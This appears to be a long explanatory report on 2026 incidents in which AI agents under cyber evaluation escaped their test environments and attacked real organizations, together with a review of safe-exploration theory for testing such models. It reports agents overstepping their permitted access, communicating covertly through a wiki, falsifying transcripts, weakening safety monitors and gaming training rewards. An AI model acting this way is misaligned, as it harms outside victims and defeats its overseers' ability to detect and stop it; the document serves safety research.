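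Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, detected the July attack before OpenAI did. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to the blogger Dubach. Three days later, it disclosed the attack publicly without naming a culprit. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* explains that the company did not know who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the day after the disclosure, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

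OpenAI's August technical report describes how the company discovered its own role. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's systems. The activity was not part of the attack on Hugging Face, but responders investigating it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files. On 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the breach, and that its own investigation had found the address of an OpenAI server. Nine days had passed since the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, the company might have taken much longer to make the connection.

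OpenAI also had earlier warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team observed agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an evaluation, which they allowed to continue. Another alert on 5 July revealed that agents had gained control of an internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again the next day. The company acknowledged that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered a faster response.

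These warnings were a kind of reading, and SafeOpt would have used each one to decide which experiments were still safe. The first came 55 days before OpenAI understood what had happened, but the information did not reach everyone who needed it. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know that the agents had set up a way to communicate with one another, or what that meant.

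Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company found its first three cases by reviewing old test transcripts after OpenAI's announcement. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the review covered 141,006 runs, of which six were affected, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic began on 23 July, had identified all three incidents by the next day and informed the organizations on 27 July. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) reports that two of the three organizations had not noticed the break-ins. Neither the tester nor the victim had raised an alarm in those two cases, and both might have stayed unknown if OpenAI had not disclosed its own incident.

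Anthropic took even longer to discover a fourth case, in which an early version of Claude broke into outside systems in January. It discovered this only in August, despite its earlier review, according to a Reuters account cited in ynet's *גוגל חושפת מודל AI חדש, אבל לא ממהרת לשחרר אותו לציבור*. If the first review covered the January test, it found at most three of the four incidents.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was the fastest to respond. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), its security team noticed unusual outgoing data on the morning of 28 July. The staff running the test began reviewing the agents' activity within minutes, and within an hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines. A review of all 122 runs then found unauthorized actions against real people and organizations in 10 of them. Nine of the ten used Anthropic's Mythos 5, about 21% of that model's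 43 runs.

Even so, the activity had begun three days before the alert, which came from the institute's general security monitoring because AISI had no system for monitoring the evaluation as it ran. The investigation found no resulting harm, but AISI concluded that several cases had come close to causing it, and that preventing it had depended on people outside the test recognizing malicious material and refusing it. These people did not know the test was taking place.

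In October the target was again the first to notice. The company Trajectory Labs was testing agents on an impossible task, with instructions never to give up. Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?* (2026) reports that on 20 October about 40 of these agents turned to the website of Epoch AI, whose staff spotted the suspicious traffic. A decoy then received 36,411 requests from the agents in three hours. Trajectory Labs suspended all its safety tests on 2 November, 13 days after the first incident. It identified the model as Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI had not independently verified this. A single cautious agent would have been much harder to spot than traffic on this scale.

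### When the testers know and others do not

Sometimes the people running a test learn of a violation but don't disclose it. Earlier in 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki to exchange messages. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that the company confirmed the incident on 5 September, after Reuters had published its own investigation. According to Fortune (2026), unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees and argued that the industry lacks a standard for disclosing such incidents. It did not say when it had learned of the incident.

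In another case, outside investigators supplied important details. A report by the firm Asymmetric Security, which The Indian Express summarized in October, found that agents linked to OpenAI had gained access to private test versions of live government websites. If a company keeps an incident to itself, evaluators elsewhere can't count it when they estimate how often tests go wrong, just as they couldn't if nobody had noticed it.

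Detecting a violation quickly is also of little use if nobody can act on it. In one OpenAI test, monitoring picked up an agent's unauthorized internet connection within minutes, but the automatic stop failed and the agent carried on for more than two hours, ynet reports. GoSafe, the algorithm that lets a robot try uncertified controllers, guarantees safety only if the backup takes over before any harm occurs, so a monitor without a working stop would not meet that condition.

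Monitoring may become less reliable as agents become more capable. OpenAI disclosed on 20 October that two of its agents had weakened safety monitoring during internal coding tasks. According to Thezvi's commentary on Argon, the model can often defeat monitors that read its written reasoning, though doing so reduces its performance on hard tasks.

Measuring a model's full skill can make violations harder to detect. OpenAI and AISI both switched off the filters that block dangerous requests in ordinary use so that they could measure what their models were fully capable of. OpenAI believes that the safeguards in its public products would have recognized the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. Evaluators who remove such safeguards therefore need another way to detect violations, one that can raise an alarm without restricting the model.

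### Near misses as evidence

The year's incidents can be read more favourably. The evaluators or their targets noticed them, the known harm was limited, and the industry learned something from each. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* argues that a near miss is valuable because people can learn from it without first suffering a catastrophe. It calls for a short standard record of each case, covering the task, the boundary the agent crossed, how someone detected it and what followed. In October three US agencies published voluntary practices that treat such "control incidents" as a separate category.

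There is good evidence that this kind of learning works. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its transcripts, and Anthropic urged other laboratories to do the same. AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour that may have gone unnoticed. A single near miss can also show that an assumption is false. After July 2026, nobody could still assume that a test environment would stay isolated just because its designers believed it was isolated.

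Estimating how often violations occur requires accounting for undetected cases as well as known ones. The known incidents came to light because a victim was watching its systems, an alarm went off or someone later searched the records. The most destructive kinds of harm would be hard to overlook, which is some reason to think the unknown cases were not catastrophic. But stolen passwords, copied data or hidden access can go unnoticed for a long time and cause damage later.

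An algorithm that learns from its violations would not correct for those its monitor misses. The conformal method described earlier widens its intervals after each violation, which keeps the share of unsafe queries within a target that the user chooses. If the target were 10% and the monitor noticed only half of all violations, the algorithm would hold the recorded share at 10% while the true share was 20%. Detecting violations late would also leave the intervals too narrow in the meantime. If evaluators ran 1,000 tests a week and took three months to discover a violation, they would run about 13,000 more tests before the intervals widened.

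The absence of an alarm is therefore stronger evidence of safety when the monitor misses fewer violations. Suppose a test has a 10% chance of causing a violation. If the monitor detects 95% of violations and raises no alarm, the chance that one occurred falls to about 0.6%. If it detects only half, the chance is still about 5%. To use the absence of an alarm as evidence of safety, evaluators would have to know how many violations their monitor misses, which they can't learn from successful detections alone.

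A partial remedy is to estimate how many violations were missed, using a method ecologists use to count animals they cannot all see. Two teams search the same records independently. If one finds eight violations, the other finds six, and four are on both lists, the second team has found half of the first team's violations. Assuming it also found half of all violations, there are 12 in total. The teams found 10 between them, so they missed two. The estimate depends on the searches being independent and every violation being equally easy to find. It also leaves out violations that left no trace in the records, since neither team could find them.

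The records may be incomplete or false. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators spent six days at OpenAI examining the Hugging Face attack. They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, far too much for people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, at a cost of around $400,000 in computing credits. A small part of the relevant activity was missing from the data. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained passages that the agents had falsified, although always on a small scale.

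For a near miss to be useful, evaluators also need to know why it happened. METR wants independent investigators to establish which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived anyone, whether a particular training run had reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned remedies would address the cause. METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. A developer that releases or trains several models in that time would be choosing its next experiments before it understood the last violation.

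One of the three investigators, writing on Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". A year without further warnings wouldn't show whether this forecast was right, because evaluators could have made their tests safer or their agents could have become better at avoiding notice. To tell the two apart, evaluators could plant violations in their own tests and count how many the monitors catch, though the count would cover only the kinds of violations they had thought to plant. AISI already tries to defeat AI companies' internal monitors for a related purpose.

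## What can be guaranteed when one violation cannot be undone?

Evaluators can learn from a near miss because it does no irreparable harm. If a test leads to a dangerous model being stolen, nobody can recall the copies, and later careful tests cannot make up for it. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) use "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, including smaller cases such as a serious medical error or a robotic vehicle crash. They point out that nearly all of learning theory assumes that no single mistake is too harmful.

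### Why learning theory allows mistakes

Theorists usually judge a learning algorithm by its regret, which is the total reward of a good benchmark policy minus the learner's own total. The usual goal is sublinear regret, meaning that total regret may keep growing but the average per round falls to zero. For example, a learner with a regret of 100 after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million counts as successful, because its average regret falls from 0.01 to 0.001 per round. But if each unit of regret is an irreparable accident, the learner has caused 1,000 such accidents.

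Different branches of learning theory rule out catastrophe through different assumptions. In the standard model of online learning, an action has no permanent effect on the environment. Reinforcement learning usually assumes either that the agent can undo every action or that the environment resets after each episode. The zero-violation methods for CMDPs make the second assumption. In bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards, it is enough to assume a limit on how bad a reward can be.

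Without any such assumption, a learner can only guess. Liaw and Plaut illustrate this with the "Heaven or Hell problem" in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025). One of two untried actions brings unlimited gain and the other unlimited loss, and the agent cannot tell which is which before it acts. It must get that information from another source, such as a mentor who knows what to do or prior knowledge of how the world might work.

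The theorems in this field concern a learner that acts in an unknown environment. In a dangerous capability evaluation, the learner is the evaluator, the actions are tests, and the AI model is part of the environment. The match is imperfect because the model also acts. Once the evaluator starts a test, the model may take many actions before the evaluator makes another decision.

### How small risks add up

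If each test has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n tests is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Risk per test | After 100 tests | After 500 tests | After 5,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 39% | 99.3% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 5% | 39% |
| 0.002% | 0.2% | 1% | 10% |

If each test carries an independent 0.1% risk of a violation, the chance of at least one violation in 500 tests is 39%. To keep that chance at 1%, evaluators would need a risk of about 1 in 50,000 per test.

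The calculation assumes that the risk stays the same after each safe test. Whether this is true depends on the source of the risk. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that the test environment has a flaw that would let the model escape on every run. If the first run is safe, the flaw does not exist, so 500 identical runs have a total risk of 0.1%. The risk adds up if each test could fail for a new reason, for example because the model, its tools or the task has changed. Most testing programmes probably fall between these cases.

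A programme with no planned end can keep its total risk low only if the risk per test falls fast enough. If the risk of the nth test is 0.1% divided by n², the total never exceeds about 0.16%. If it is 0.1% divided by n, the total is still below 0.7% after 500 tests, but a violation eventually becomes almost certain. In tests of successive AI models, the risk per test may instead rise as the models become more capable, unless containment improves at least as fast.

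### Why an agent that tries everything destroys itself

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows that an agent cannot limit the danger enough just by exploring less and less often if it must also meet a common standard of success.

The standard is asymptotic optimality. An agent meets it if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, its expected future reward eventually approaches the best available from its current situation. This standard is weak in one respect, because an agent that has fallen into a trap can meet it by doing as well as possible inside the trap.

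The theorem states that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible to such an agent. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or incapacitated. "Incapacitated" means that after some point it never again has a recognizable opportunity to cause its own destruction with even a small fixed probability. Cohen and colleagues argue that a real-world agent would have to lose much of its power to act before it was incapacitated in this sense.

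The theorem needs one assumption about the true environment, called "No Heaven", which is that no course of action leads to almost perfect rewards forever. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Suppose the agent tries some plan a few times and then gives it up for good, although it keeps getting opportunities to try again.
2. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the true one until the agent tries the plan once more, and then gives perfect rewards forever.
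3. The agent's experience is the same in both environments, so it never tries the plan again in the second one either. It therefore misses the perfect rewards there and is not asymptotically optimal, which contradicts the starting assumption.
4. The agent must therefore keep trying every plan. If one of them destroys it with a probability of at least ε each time, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which falls to zero.

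One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out. He never did, though it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

The theorem shows the danger of insisting that experiments settle every doubt about a model, since some of those experiments could cause the catastrophe that the evaluators fear. Disaster is not inevitable, because evaluators can decide that some questions are not worth the risk of answering. The theorem also does not establish how soon a disaster would happen.

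Cohen and colleagues propose a different agent, Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. The more Mentee expects to learn from the mentor, the more likely it is to defer. It starts with finite uncertainty, so it defers less often over time, and it eventually performs at least as well as the mentor.

In a simulated 10-by-10 grid with permanent traps, Mentee could ask for help from a mentor who avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. It asked in about 7% of steps and earned more reward than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. However, the guarantee covers only Mentee's exploration, so a mistaken belief could still destroy Mentee when it acts on its own beliefs.

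### Learning from a mentor without seeing the risk

Plaut and colleagues ask when an agent can avoid catastrophe almost as reliably as its mentor. In each round, the agent sees a situation x and either chooses an action y or asks the mentor what to do. The payoff μ(x, y) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The overall probability of avoiding catastrophe is the product of the payoffs from all rounds.

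Regret here is the mentor's overall probability of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. If those probabilities are 0.99 and 0.96, the regret is 0.03. The aim is for both the regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question to approach zero as the number of rounds grows.

The agent never observes the payoffs. This is realistic, because after an uneventful test evaluators know that no catastrophe happened, but not whether its probability was 1 in 10 or 1 in a million. Near misses give only a rough indication of the risk.

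To use the mentor's earlier answers, the agent needs a link between similar situations. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization, which says that

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · d(x, x′),

where π(x) is the mentor's action in situation x. In words, if the agent in situation x copies what the mentor did in a similar situation x′, the added risk is at most L times the distance between the two. SafeOpt's Lipschitz condition limits how fast the safety value changes between settings. Local generalization limits only the cost of reusing an answer, so the danger itself may differ greatly between neighbouring situations.

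For example, suppose a planner must decide whether to run or cancel each of 500 tests. A number x from 0 to 1 describes how much outside access a test needs. The mentor, a security engineer, runs every test below some cut-off, cancels the rest and never causes a catastrophe. Let L be 0.02. The engineer has said to run a test at x = 0.30, and the planner now faces one at 0.35. Reusing the answer adds a risk of at most 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1%. If the planner did this for all 500 tests, each time with an answer 0.05 away, the total risk could reach 39%. To keep it to 1%, the planner would need answers within 0.001 of each new test, and a longer programme would need even closer ones.

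Knowing what kind of rule the mentor follows helps much more. If the planner knows there is a single cut-off, a "run" at 0.30 settles every test below 0.30, and a "cancel" at 0.62 settles every test above 0.62. The planner only has to ask about tests in between, and each answer narrows the gap. If the tests are spread evenly over the range and the cut-off is near the middle, the planner asks about 12 questions in 500 tests and always does what the engineer would have done.

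### When help works and when it fails

Plaut and colleagues prove that without such a rule, any algorithm that asks the mentor in a vanishing share of rounds has, in the worst case, a regret that approaches 1, which means the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. This is true even if the agent knows L and all the situations in advance.

The proof divides the range from 0 to 1 into many sections. In each section one of two actions is perfectly safe, and knowing which one it is doesn't help in any other section. Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and L = 1. The wrong action then has a risk of catastrophe of at most 1 in 20,000, and 1 in 40,000 on average. An agent that asks 1,000 questions can learn the right action in at most 1,000 sections. It has to guess in the rest, so it takes the wrong action in about 450,000 rounds. These small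 risks add up, leaving the agent about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

The positive theorem requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. It is 1 for cut-off rules, because no such rule cancels a test at 0.3 but runs one at 0.6. If the VC dimension is finite and no narrow range of situations is too common, both the regret and the share of questions approach zero. They also approach zero if the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure that allows an adversary to choose every situation.

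The algorithm behind this result keeps a weight for each candidate policy. It queries the mentor at random times and lowers the weights of policies that do not match the answers, which limits how often it makes a mistake. It also queries whenever the mentor has never taken the proposed action in a similar enough situation, which limits how bad a mistake can be.

The guarantee weakens quickly as situations take more numbers to describe. With n numbers, the bound on regret over T rounds shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+1)), ignoring constants and logarithms. Halving the bound therefore takes 8 times as many rounds with one number and about 2 million times as many with ten. The number of questions to the mentor grows in proportion to T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), which gives about 720,000 for ten numbers and a million rounds. An agent that asks this many questions still relies heavily on its mentor,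 and ten numbers would be a very short description of an AI model and its test environment.

### Who could be the mentor?

Both results measure the agent against its mentor, so they guarantee safety only to the extent that the mentor is safe. If the mentor's own choices carry a 0.1% risk of catastrophe per test, an agent that copies them perfectly has no regret but a 39% chance of catastrophe over 500 tests. Plaut and colleagues want high-stakes applications to have a mentor who is almost always safe. If no such mentor exists, they suggest it may be better to avoid the application.

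Nobody has experience testing models more capable than any that exist, but a mentor only has to choose a safe action, not predict what a model can do. For example, a security engineer may know how to disconnect a machine from every network without knowing how well the model running on it can hack. The engineer's advice could remain sound for a more capable model if the precautions are strict enough.

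Tests with weaker isolation may reveal more, but it is harder to find a mentor for them. Experts can misjudge these tests, as OpenAI's staff did two weeks before the Hugging Face attack, when they let an evaluation continue. A mentor who always says "cancel" would avoid such errors, but the evaluators would learn nothing about the model.

Local generalization may also fail from one model to the next. GPT-6 Astra defeated the barriers in AISI's Zero Energy network, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did not. If real barriers had been about as strong, an expert's advice to run a test could have been right for Sol and dangerous for Astra. Local generalization could still hold if the description of the situation placed the two models far apart. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm doesn't require the value of L, but it does require a way to detect unfamiliar situations. Evaluators would have to recognize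 that a new model was unfamiliar in the relevant way before they had tested it.

### Abstaining instead of asking

When no mentor is available, the agent may still be able to do nothing. In Liaw and Plaut's model, abstaining always earns a reward of 0, while committing to a policy prepared in advance can earn at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy is known to work in one familiar situation, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from that situation, so the possible loss grows as situations become less familiar.

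Liaw and Plaut prove two negative results. First, an algorithm that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret if very unfamiliar situations are common enough. This affects standard bandit algorithms, which begin by trying every option. Second, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret if the agent meets only very unfamiliar situations. Committing might earn 1 every time or cause an enormous loss, and the agent cannot find out which without committing, so the only safe course is to abstain every time.

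Liaw and Plaut's algorithm abstains outside a trusted region around the familiar situation. It divides the region into small cells and commits in each cell until the results show that committing there is harmful. It therefore learns partly from real losses, and the size of the trusted region limits how large those losses can be. SafeOpt instead excludes a setting until evidence shows that it is safe.

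The limit loosens as the planned number of rounds T increases, because the radius of the region is the natural logarithm of T, which is 6.9 for a thousand rounds and 13.8 for a million. A longer run can make up for a larger loss, so the agent may take larger risks. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is absolutely irreparable, because a long enough run can make up for any loss. This doesn't describe the theft of an AI model well, since later successes don't bring the stolen model back.

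For evaluators, abstaining would mean not running a test, which is safe only if nobody uses the model in the meantime. A developer that skips a test and releases the model anyway has committed without taking a measurement. Locking the model away is closer to a true fallback, though someone could still steal it. Stopping a test already running is less dependable, because an automatic stop can fail, as OpenAI's did.

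### Assuming the worst about anything new

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that, rather than doing nothing, acts cautiously by assuming the worst about anything unfamiliar. The agent starts with a list of possible world-models, each with a prior probability, and updates the probabilities as it gathers data. It then takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95%, and follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models. It tends to ask a mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better, and it always asks if every option has a worst-case value of zero.

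Let E be an event that has never happened, such as a particular catastrophe. The theorem says that the probability of the agent ever being the first to cause E is at most

(1 − β)/w,

where w is the prior probability of a certain pessimistic copy of the true world. The copy behaves exactly like the true world until E happens and gives no reward afterwards. As long as E has not happened, no data can tell the two apart, so the copy stays plausible. If β is high enough, the copy is always among the models the agent considers, and any action that would cause E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore does something else or asks the mentor. If w is 1 in 100,000, for example, keeping the risk below 1% takes a β of at least 99.99999%.

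The designers do not have to define the catastrophe or even recognize it when it happens. This matters for AI tests, in which violations may go unnoticed for months. However, the agent's list of world-models must include the true world, and a computer must be able to check, within certain limits on time and memory, whether E has happened. The mentor must also be someone who would not cause E. Cohen and Hutter concede that the calculations are feasible only for very simple lists.

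The theorem covers harmless events as well as harmful ones. Connecting a more capable model to the internet for the first time would be a new event, so a sufficiently pessimistic evaluator would probably leave it to the mentor. Much of what evaluators want to learn comes from doing something for the first time, so this form of caution still requires them to find a mentor.

### A bound on the probability of harm

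*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to individual actions. The method uses a set of theories about the world, each of which predicts how likely an action is to cause harm. Nobody knows which theory is true, so the method uses the highest probability of harm predicted by any theory that is still plausible.

The method ranks theories by their probability given the data. It counts a theory as plausible if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true risk never exceeds the highest risk that any plausible theory predicts, even if conditions change over time.

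Suppose evaluators have three theories about a proposed test.

| Theory | Probability given the data | Share of the running total | Predicted risk of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The isolation is sound | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.1% |
| The isolation has a minor flaw | 0.25 | 0.26 | 1% |
| The model knows a way out | 0.05 | 0.05 | 40% |

With α = 0.1, the method drops the third theory and gives a bound of 1%. But if the three theories were equally likely at the start and δ is 0.05, α has to be below 0.017, so the third theory stays and the bound is 40%. The probability-weighted average risk would be only 2.3%. To lower the bound, the evaluators would have to gather enough evidence against the third theory, without running the test itself, to push its share below α.

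In simulations of the method, an agent repeatedly chose one of ten options, and a reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the run. With a low α, the check rejected almost every action. With an α close to 1, it rejected few, and explosions were frequent. Even a check that used the true risks allowed many explosions when its limit was 10% per action. Bengio and colleagues note that 25 actions with a 10% risk each would have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion. A limit on the risk of each action must therefore account for how many actions will follow.

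Such a check could sit between a tested AI model and its tools and block individual actions, so it would not depend on the evaluator making one correct decision at the start. But like the filters that OpenAI and AISI switched off for their tests, it could also hide what the model can do. Bengio and colleagues also leave to future work how to produce the harm data the check would learn from.

Those data may be unreliable. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another might predict when a monitor records harm. The two make the same predictions while the monitor works, but if it fails, the records fit the wrong theory better. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a system could count tampering with the record as a harm in itself and avoid the first instance of it.

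The bound also requires the true theory to be among those considered. Bengio's informal account of the approach, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, calls missing hypotheses the really serious danger. An unnecessary theory only makes the system too cautious, but a missing one can make it confidently wrong about harm. Bengio proposes including every theory that people have written down, so that the system would overlook only dangers that humans have overlooked too. Such dangers are a real concern for a near-threshold model. For example, a list of the attack routes that AISI expected in Zero Energy would not have included the router error.

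## Which parts of safe exploration can guide tests of near-threshold models?

SafeOpt will not query a setting it hasn't certified as safe, even one that would reveal the best value. Its safety guarantee can fail with probability up to δ, but δ doesn't rise when a query is especially valuable. A cost-benefit rule instead assigns a penalty to violations and accepts the risk of one if the information is worth more, much as the weight λ penalizes expected costs in a CMDP. Evaluators of a near-threshold model have to choose between a constraint and a penalty, because the choice determines which tests they may run.

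### What a test is worth

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and releasing a dangerous model without recognizing it would cause a loss of 100. Releasing the model untested has an expected loss of 10. A test that recognizes a dangerous model 80% of the time and raises no false alarms would cut this to 2, so the test is worth up to 8. If an accident during the test would also cause a loss of 100, the test is worth running as long as the probability of an accident is below 8%. If an accident would cause a loss of 1,000, the probability must be below 0.8%.

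The 8% is an average over safe and dangerous models. If only a dangerous model could cause an accident, that average would mean that a dangerous model causes an accident in 80% of tests.

The result also depends on what the developer would do without the test. Suppose releasing the model would bring a benefit of 5. Without a test, the expected loss of 10 outweighs this benefit, so a careful developer would not release the model. With the test, the model passes 92% of the time, so the average benefit is 4.6 and the expected loss is 2. The test is then worth 2.6 instead of 8, and an accident that causes a loss of 100 is acceptable only if its probability is below 2.6%. The test is worth nothing to a developer that would release the model whatever the result.

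Nobody knows these numbers in practice, so the table shows how much the answer changes when each one varies within a plausible range.

| | Least favourable to testing | Worked case | Most favourable to testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is dangerous | 2% | 10% | 30% |
| Chance that the test recognizes a dangerous model | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| Value of the test, for a loss of 100 on release | 1 | 8 | 27 |
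| Cost of a test accident | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Highest acceptable probability of an accident | 0.01% | 0.8% | 27% |

If evaluators average over the possible losses, the largest one dominates the result. When an accident is equally likely to cause a loss of 100 or 10,000, the average loss is 5,050 and the highest acceptable probability in the worked case is 0.16%, only about twice the 0.08% that would apply if the loss were certain to be 10,000. A small chance of an enormous loss can therefore make a cost-benefit rule almost as strict as a constraint.

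However, releasing a dangerous model could be just as catastrophic as an accident. If both would cause the same loss, the limit is 8% whether that loss is 100 or a million, because its size cancels out. Under a cost-benefit rule, the severity of a possible accident is therefore not enough to rule out a test.

The case for a constraint is strongest when an accident would be irreversible and would hurt people who never agreed to the risk, and when nobody can estimate its probability well. A developer could justify almost any test by choosing convenient numbers from the table. An auditor can check a fixed limit without having to agree on what the information is worth.

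Weighing a test's risk against its value works best when refusing to test would also be dangerous, for example because people already use the model. SafeOpt doesn't account for the harm that comes from not knowing what the model can do. Setting a fixed limit on risk also involves this weighing, though implicitly. A limit of zero would forbid every test, since no isolation is perfect, and choosing 1 in 10,000 over 1 in 100 requires some view of what testing is worth.

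Evaluators could cap the probability of severe, irreversible harm across the whole testing programme, then choose among the tests that fit under the cap by assigning penalties to lesser harms. A crashed test server would incur a penalty, while the risk of a dangerous model being stolen would count towards the cap.

### Five procedures that could carry over

Evaluators could adopt some of SafeOpt's practices when testing AI models, although its theorem applies to those tests only if its assumptions hold. The examples below treat the test conditions as the input.

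One practice evaluators can borrow is to base the decision whether to proceed on the pessimistic bound instead of the observed rate. They would choose a warning sign they can count, such as attempts to leave the test environment, and set the highest rate they will accept. They would then compare this limit with the upper end of their confidence interval. After 100 independent runs without an attempt, the true rate could still be as high as 3% at 95% confidence. To show that it is below 1%, they would need 299 runs with no attempts, or 473 with one.

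This bound covers only the conditions already tested. Before moving to new conditions, evaluators would have to add an allowance for how much the rate could rise, as L · d(x, x′) does in SafeOpt. With a limit of 5% and an upper bound of 3%, they could proceed only if the allowance were at most 2 percentage points. They cannot measure the allowance in advance, so it has to be an explicit assumption. Barnett and Thiergart argue that effective regulation needs evaluators to state such assumptions openly. If the test measures a capability, the allowance should also cover what outsiders will find later, because no testers can draw out everything that the internet will after release, as thezvi points out in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*.

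A second procedure is to widen the test conditions one at a time. Evaluators would repeat the test after each change until the bound is tight enough, and return to the previous conditions if the warning signs increase. A bad result would then point to a single cause. An early version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applied a similar idea to training by requiring tests at least every time effective compute doubled.

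Small steps don't test every combination of conditions. If five conditions can each be on or off, there are 32 combinations, and switching them on one by one tests only six. Long runs without network access and short runs with it might both be harmless, while long runs with it are dangerous. Tests of a new model also need to start again in isolation, just as the drone algorithm needed at least one certified controller at every new speed.

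Evaluators can also avoid risk by running only tests whose results could change what they permit next. Before each test, they would write down what every possible result would allow or forbid. If every result would lead to the same decision, they can skip the test. For example, if a developer has already decided to protect a model as though it were at the highest capability threshold, a risky test that could only confirm this decision has little value. SafeOpt applies a similar filter by querying only points that could expand the set it considers safe (potential expanders) or could be the optimum (potential maximizers).

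AISI has released a tool, optstop, that partly automates such choices. It keeps running an evaluation where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough. It is meant to save computing power, so it would still need a separate rule for deciding which tests are safe to run.

Evaluators should also set the stopping rule beforehand, because they may be tempted to change it once they see results. Suppose someone runs a standard test with a 5% error rate, checks it ten times as the data come in, and stops at the first significant result. When there is no real effect, they will get a false positive about 19% of the time. SafeOpt avoids this problem because its confidence intervals are valid in all rounds at once.

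The rule should also state which alarms will end a test. OpenAI adopted such a rule in August 2026. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*, the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of identifying suspicious activity. If staff cannot show within that time that a serious warning is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. Doubt is also a reason to pause in SafeOpt.

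The last procedure is to keep a fallback ready and check that it works before the test begins. An agent that acts every ten seconds can take 180 actions in half an hour, so a human decision may come too late. Participants in a workshop held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave the same warning about agent failures, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Evaluators could trigger the fallback, measure how long it takes to stop the agent, and run only tests in which serious harm would take longer than that to develop.

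A fallback can also be an earlier version of the model. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company noticed in February that its model Mythos Preview was learning to earn training rewards without properly completing the tasks. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from a copy saved before the behaviour appeared. Restoring an earlier copy can undo unwanted learning inside the company, but it can't reverse harm already done to someone else's systems.

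### What changed after the incidents of 2026

The AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its highest-risk hacking tests after its agents targeted real people and organizations. It committed to three changes before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, monitoring during each test, and a review of how it designs tests and their environments. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that the institute had made all three changes and could resume most of its evaluations. The agents had internet access because a real attacker would have it, so the tighter controls may make some tests less realistic.

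Anthropic paused outside organizations' hacking tests of its unreleased models and, briefly, its own. It acknowledged that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Both kinds of test have resumed under new practices. By default, evaluators isolate the test environment and verify the isolation before every evaluation. They also have the model, under close supervision, look for weaknesses in the environment before the real test. If a test needs internet access, Anthropic and the evaluators first consider whether they can reliably detect and halt any run that exceeds its permitted scope. Anthropic also asks evaluators to confirm that each task can be solved, because agents given an impossible task often look for a way around the rules.

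In April, before it discovered the incidents, Anthropic froze changes for about a month to its reinforcement learning environments, the tasks and settings in which models learn. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use and required each repaired one to pass a new review before being used in training again. After the incidents, it paused the riskier environments for several weeks.

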